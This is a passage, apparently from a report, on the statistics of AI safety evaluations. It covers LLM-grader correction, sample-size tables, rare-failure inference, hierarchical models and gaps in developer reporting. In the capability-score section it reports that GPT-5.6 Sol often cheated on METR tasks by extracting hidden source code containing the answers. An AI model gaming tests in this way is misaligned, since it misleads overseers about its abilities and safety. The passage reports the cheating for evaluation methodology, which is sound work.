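true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model E in the worked example, this gives (0.1115 + 0.93 − 1) / 0.83, or 5%, which removes the false trend. But if people had labeled only model A's responses and the evaluator had assumed that the grader was equally good on E, using A's specificity of 0.98 would give E a corrected rate of 10.4%, and almost all of the false trend would remain.

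*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing labels between models in this way can reverse a comparison. The study used exam questions, not safety tests. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. The correction divides by J, so a low J greatly magnifies any error in the input estimates. In one such comparison, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

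The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 safe and ten unsafe responses from model E, and the grader labels its responses to 200 prompts. The standard error rises from 2.2 percentage points for the uncorrected rate to about 4.0 for the corrected one. With unlimited prompts, the corrected rate's standard error would still be about 3.0 points, because the evaluator estimates the grader's error rates from only 110 human labels.

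With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendation systems, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates that used it were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a method for choosing which kinds of response to label to make the interval narrower.

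Fiedler found that another estimator, PPI++, coped better with weak graders. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled subsample and adjusts it for how typical the grader found that subsample:

estimated rate = human rate in subsample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in subsample)

λ controls the size of the adjustment, and the method chooses it to reduce the variance. Suppose people find that 5% of the subsample is unsafe, while the grader flags 12% of the subsample and 11% of all responses. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 4%. The method generally needs a new subsample for each model.

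An option that takes less work is to have people check only the responses that the grader flags, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. In the worked example, they would confirm 45 failures per 1,000 responses for both A and E, which gives a rate of 4.5% for each and removes the false trend. With 200 prompts, people would have to check only about 22 of E's responses, and the standard error would be about 1.5 points. This method can't find the unsafe responses that the grader missed. If a newer model's style lowers the grader's sensitivity, as stories did for three of the four graders that Eiras and colleagues tested, the model will still look safer than it is. An evaluator can check for this by having people label a random sample of the unflagged responses.

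### Errors in the capability score

Improving the safety scores does nothing for errors along the horizontal axis. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had difficulty placing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its scale of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

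| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so capability scores are sensitive to wording too.

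Cheating is a particular problem for a safety trend because it may count on both axes. An evaluator might treat it as a safety failure, which raises the model's failure rate, and as a failed task, which lowers its capability score. Suppose the five-model example had a sixth model with a failure rate of 20%, and its capability score was 145 if cheating counted as a failed task and 175 if it counted as a success. With the same safety data, the slope through all six models would be −0.58 in the first case and +0.02 in the second, so the downward trend would disappear.

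Random errors in measured capability have a more predictable effect, which is to flatten the slope on average. If a model's measured capability is unusually high, the error likely raised it, and the model's true capability is probably closer to the average. Its failure rate reflects its true capability, but the graph plots it at its measured capability. The errors therefore spread the points horizontally without a matching change in their failure rates.

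For a straight line, the average effect is:

expected slope = true slope × reliability of the capability scores

Suppose five models have measured time horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and an evaluator plots them on a scale where each doubling is one step. If every estimate were as uncertain as METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule, the reliability (the share of variance in the plotted values that reflects real differences between models) would be about 0.77. A true fall of 2 percentage points per doubling would then appear on average as a fall of about 1.5 points.

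An evaluator who knows the reliability can divide the slope by it, which also widens the confidence interval. This correction works for random errors unrelated to safety, but not for an error like the one in the sixth model's score, which depends on how the evaluator treats that model's misbehaviour.

The choice of scale can also change the shape of a trend, even if every measurement is exact. Suppose the five models with horizons from 1 to 16 hours have failure rates of 18%, 16%, 14%, 12% and 10%. The rate falls by 2 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon, so the plot is a straight line if the doublings are equally spaced on the axis. If the evaluator spaces the hours equally instead, the plot is a curve that falls steeply at first and then levels off, because the first 2-point fall is spread over one hour of horizon and the last over eight.

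A straight line fitted to the horizon in hours still looks like a good fit, with a correlation of −0.93. But for a model with a 32-hour horizon, it predicts a failure rate of 1.5%, while the line fitted to doublings of the horizon predicts 8%. Spearman's correlation is −1 on both scales, so it gives no reason to prefer either forecast.

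## Sample sizes and reporting for different claims

The data an evaluator needs depends on which of the four claims they want to make. Testing two models on more prompts can establish that they differ. Showing an association requires more models, supporting a causal claim requires controlled comparisons, and testing a forecast requires new releases.

### A difference between two models

Suppose an evaluator gives each of two models its own set of n independent prompts and collects one response per prompt. To have 80% power to tell failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the usual 5% threshold, each set needs

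n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 5%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts per model. The table also covers two other cases. In the first, both models are given the same prompts, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. In the second, each prompt set contains five variants of each request, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5.

| Failure rates | Prompts per model: separate sets | Prompts per model: shared set | Prompts per model: separate sets of five-variant requests |
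|---|---|---|---|
| 18% and 8% | 170 | 90 | 520 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 230 | 1,300 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 | 480 | 2,700 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 2,500 | 14,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 25,000 | 141,000 |

The 200 prompts in the five-model example are enough to distinguish A from E, but not two models that both fail rarely. Detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 11 times as many prompts as detecting a drop from 10% to 5%.

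The saving from shared prompts depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, which an evaluator should estimate from earlier data. At a correlation of 0.3, separating 10% from 5% takes about 310 shared prompts instead of 230. Clustering matters less in a shared set if a request's variants are hard for both models, because the difficulty then cancels out. Miller gives a version of the sample-size formula that calculates the clustering from the differences between the models' scores.

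Extra responses per prompt help most when prompts are scarce and the model's behaviour is very random. In Miller's example with 198 questions, two-thirds of each model's variance comes from randomness in its answers. Going from one response per question to ten cuts the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power from about 13 percentage points to about 7. Both figures use a corrected variance.

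All these numbers apply to a single wording of the requests. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that wording shifts each model's failure rate by about three points relative to other models. If so, an evaluator who uses only one wording can't reliably distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 5% rate for requests in general, however many prompts they run. They would need at least six wordings. With ten, about 520 shared prompts would be enough.

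### An association across models

Even if scores have no measurement error, an evaluator needs 29 models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 and 85 to detect one of 0.3. Extra prompts can't make up for having too few models, because they don't show where an untested model would fall.

Suppose an evaluator can collect only 6,400 responses, and models' true failure rates vary as much as in the five-model example. If the true correlation is 0.5, testing five models on 1,280 prompts each gives about 12% power. Testing 32 unrelated models on 200 prompts each gives about 68%, although each score is much noisier. Even with unlimited prompts, the five-model study would have only 13% power.

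### Causes and forecasts

For a causal claim, the evaluator needs pairs of models that differ only in capability, such as the same model at two reasoning levels or the same training recipe at two sizes. Each model family then counts as one observation. If the effect of capability varies between families by as much as its average size, a standard test needs ten families to reach 80% power. If it varies by twice its average size, the test needs 34. The reasoning experiment on o1-preview and o1-mini covered only one family.

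Fitting the trend to more models makes a forecast more precise only up to a point. If models' failure rates typically fall four percentage points from the trend line, the 95% prediction interval extends about eight points on either side of it, even when the evaluator knows the line exactly.

Publishing a trend line's forecast before a model's release allows a direct comparison with a simpler rule, such as assuming that the new model will fail as often as its developer's previous one. If the two methods were equally good, the trend line would have a one in 32 chance of predicting the failure rate more accurately for all of five releases. A perfect record over fewer than five could more easily be luck.

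Such a test need not take long, because Anthropic alone released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks in 2026. But successes with one developer's closely related models would provide little evidence about other developers' models.

### When failures are rare

If a model has no failures on 200 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. A model with that rate would have no failures on 200 prompts 5% of the time, so 1.5% is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. (The two-sided intervals given earlier reach 1.8% or 1.9% because they allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.) Dividing three by the number of prompts gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, known as the rule of three.

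Two models that each get through 200 prompts without a failure therefore can't be ranked. One might fail on average once in 100 prompts and the other once in 10,000, yet the first would still have a 13% chance of no failures, compared with 98% for the second. Even a model with five failures isn't significantly different from one with none. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06 for that comparison and 0.03 if the five failures become six.

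Bandana Kaur, who works at a security company's research laboratory, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026. The calculation compares two possible failure rates. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate))ⁿ

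If the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, each safe response multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 457 safe responses and no failures, the odds are a tenth of what they were. An evaluator who first thought the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the higher rate at about 9%.

This is about a tenth of the 4,700 prompts per model needed to detect a difference between two models with those rates. But the smaller number is enough only if the model has no failures. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would get through 457 prompts without a failure only about 10% of the time. To have an 80% chance of doing so, its rate would have to be below about 0.05%. Each failure roughly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, so two failures would reduce the update towards the lower rate from tenfold to 2.5-fold.

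Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Suppose a model is tested on 520 prompts to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate. One failure still favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because a model with the higher rate would usually fail more often. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, and a clean result changes the odds by a factor of only 1.3.

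How much evidence an evaluator needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose two rates, one half the other, seem equally likely at first, and releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. Kaur calculates that, to justify release, a clean result must cover at least 914 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, about 9,200 if it is 0.1% and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds that it is the true rate.

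Kaur audited eight test suites in the same way. The table shows four of them, with power for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Upper 95% limit after no failures | Chance of no failures if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 15% | 1.2% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 19% | 0.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 23% | 0.6% | 59% |
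| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59% | 0.1% | 12% |

None of the eight suites reached 80% power for this comparison, although most did for a fall from 8% to 4%. The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the failure rates, so it doesn't assess the quality of the prompts. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts measure refusals of harmless requests, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

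The calculations also assume that the prompts are approximately independent, but variants of the same request are not. If AdvBench's 520 prompts formed groups of 25 with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 150 independent prompts. A clean result would then favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about two instead of 14. Kaur notes that substituting 150 for 520 is only approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

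A clean result on one kind of prompt also doesn't limit the failure rate on other kinds. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the messages. That gap matters for ordinary use, but the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an attack works on 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence of safety. Because attackers adapt each attempt to the last, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even one with a hundred attempts. To learn how often a team breaks unsafe models,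 developers would have to test the team on models they know to be unsafe, and few publish that rate.

Rare failures also make trends harder to measure. Suppose five models have true failure rates of 1%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. With 200 prompts per model, the scores would have a reliability of about 0.25, so most of the variation between them would be noise. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would take about 5,400 prompts each. An evaluator could use harder prompts to produce more failures, but the trend would then describe behaviour on those prompts.

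### A study for the five-model question

The five-model example suggests that more capable models fail less often. A study with a reasonable chance of detecting such a trend could look like this:

| Part of the study | Design |
|---|---|
| Models | 36, with four from each of nine developers, spread widely in capability |
| Prompts | 1,000 unrelated harmful requests, the same for every model |
| Wordings | Ten, each used for a random 100 of the requests |
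| Responses | One per prompt, plus four more on a random 100 prompts |
| Graders | Two language models from different developers |
| Human labels | Every response that either grader flags, plus 100 random unflagged responses per model |

If the true correlation between capability and failure rate were −0.5, this study would have about 82% power. This assumes that capability scores are exact, true failure rates are as spread out as in the five-model example, wording shifts the failure rate by three points, and the models are unrelated. If capability varied partly by developer, the 36 models might provide only as much information as about 28 unrelated ones, and power would fall to about 71%. If the true correlation were −0.3, the study would detect it less than 40% of the time.

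Finding 36 models would be difficult. The two Gray Swan competitions had 22 and 13, so the evaluator would have to include older models and check whether the trend still held among the newest ones. Testing the models on harmless requests would show whether the safer ones also refused more of those.

One response per prompt is enough to estimate an average failure rate. The repeats on 100 prompts measure how random each model's behaviour is. Larsen recommends more responses, up to ten when combining temperatures, but for labelling each prompt correctly. Larsen found that 89% of copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking, so it makes sense to report copyright separately.

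Two graders make it easier to find responses that need a human check. Larsen's two graders disagreed about 11% of the time on the two models they both labelled, so the results depended on the grader. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts had inconsistent labels with one grader and 27% with the other.

The study would use roughly 10,000 human labels, which would probably be its most expensive part. They are hard to avoid because running significance tests directly on a language model's grades produces too many false positives. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows this with simulations. For many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement between the grader and people was "almost perfect". In one demonstration, a real grader with "substantial agreement" would have led researchers to publish a false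 finding.

Arawjo's software does not correct a grader with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum would be far too low here. Fifteen random responses from a model that fails 8% of the time would include about one failure, which isn't enough to estimate how many failures the grader misses.

Researchers can collect responses until an estimate reaches a chosen precision, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes, instead of fixing the number of prompts in advance. But stopping as soon as a trend becomes significant raises the false-positive rate.

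### Estimating the layers together

The design has several layers of variation, from developers down to single responses. A hierarchical model is a statistical model that estimates them all at once. For this study, it could be:

logit(failure probability) = a + b × capability + developer + model + request + wording

The slope is b, and each of the last four terms is an adjustment. The developer adjustment, for example, allows for one developer's models all failing less often than their capability predicts. The statistical model treats the developer adjustments as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. It does the same for the models and the requests. Wording needs a separate adjustment for each combination of model and wording, because a wording can affect some models more than others.

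The adjustments in a layer share a curve, so each estimate draws on the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. A model with no failures on 200 prompts would get an estimated failure rate above zero, based partly on its capability and on similar models. The less data there is on a model, the more its estimate moves towards the pattern in the other models.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for fitting such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated success rate of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average would lie close to the reasoning score, because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance lay midway between the two scores, with a much wider interval. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty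 Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignore hierarchical structure can produce spurious differences between models.

The same approach can include other sources of error. A post from the UK AI Security Institute describes statistical models that score AI models and check the grader's quality at the same time. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, adds a term for runs that vary more than independent successes and failures would. They found this extra variation on both a mathematics test and an agent test.

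HiBayES is Bayesian, so the analyst has to choose a prior, a distribution describing which values seem plausible before seeing the data. With thousands of responses, the prior has little effect on the estimate of a tested model's failure rate. It has much more effect on the estimated spread between developers when there are few developers, because each one adds only one observation to that estimate.

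With only a few developers, the estimated spread between their failure rates can depend heavily on the analyst's prior. Suppose three developers' average failure rates have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logit scale. The analyst might use a half-normal prior, which is the positive half of a bell curve and gives more weight to small spreads. The most probable spread is about 0.28 if the prior has a scale of 0.1, and about 0.56 if it has a scale of 1. For an average failure rate of 10%, a spread of 0.28 implies that a new developer's rate would usually lie between 6% and 16%, while a spread of 0.56 implies a range of 4% to 25%. With 30 developers and the same standard deviation, the two priors would give much closer values of 0.46 and 0.60.

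Luettgau and colleagues actually used a scale of 0.1 for the spread between coding and reasoning, which turned out to differ by about 1.8 on the logit scale. They recommend simulating data from the prior before the analysis to see whether the results are plausible. When there are few developers, an evaluator should also report the forecast under several priors.

More data within each group doesn't solve this problem, as a simulation in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a study of a different use of language models, shows. With only two groups, a hierarchical model's 90% intervals contained the true value 86% of the time with one observation per group, but only 68% of the time with ten. A method that ignored the groups did worse, and its coverage fell from 70% to 33%.

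In HiBayES, Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. This rule could mislead an evaluator. A model with no failures on 20 prompts would have an interval from zero to about 13%, which contains model E's interval of roughly 5% to 12%. The two would count as equivalent, although the first model could be far safer. To show equivalence, an evaluator should choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check that the whole interval for the difference between the models stays within that limit in either direction.

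### What to report

Readers can judge a safety trend for themselves if the evaluator publishes:

- every model tested and the reason for choosing it, including any that the developer later withheld
- the number of failures, prompts, base requests and responses per prompt for each model
- the date, model version, temperature, system prompt, reasoning level and active safeguards, for both the safety test and the capability test
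- the grader's instructions and its error rates on each model, with the number of human labels
- an interval for the slope that reflects the scatter between models
- the slope after leaving out each model, and each developer, in turn
- a forecast for the next model, published before its release

For the five-model example, the interval for the slope would be −0.91 to −0.13. Leaving out each model in turn gives slopes between −0.56 and −0.47, so no single model produces the trend. But the p-value rises above 0.05 in four of the five cases, so leaving out one model usually leaves little evidence for the trend.

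The forecast should include a prediction interval and specify what result would count against the trend. In the example, the logit curve's interval for a model at 170 reaches 12.7%, so it would include a result of 12%, even though that is worse than the results for D and E. The evaluator should therefore also specify in advance which simpler rule the forecast has to beat.

### What developers publish

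Developers have often left out even the basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine documents on frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result, in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of prompts. None of the documents reported the correlation between related prompts or responses. Kaur describes the review as preliminary, and it doesn't cover the newest cards.

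Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts, which corresponds to a 95% interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't calculate how often a single response was harmful, which is the rate users would experience. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful.

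Anthropic's later audits used larger samples, with about 600 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 1,150 for Mythos Preview. These samples are large enough to measure fairly small differences between two models.

The summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 mostly describes changes in words rather than numbers. It describes the model's election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error", without giving the margin or the number of prompts. A reader of the summary can't tell whether the test ruled out a large decline or was too small to detect one.

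Charts can also make results look more certain than they are. In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo says that developers' error bars usually extend one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Anthropic labelled some of its error bars with the method used to calculate them but not with what they represented. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals, METR's report on time horizons, which measures capability rather than safety.
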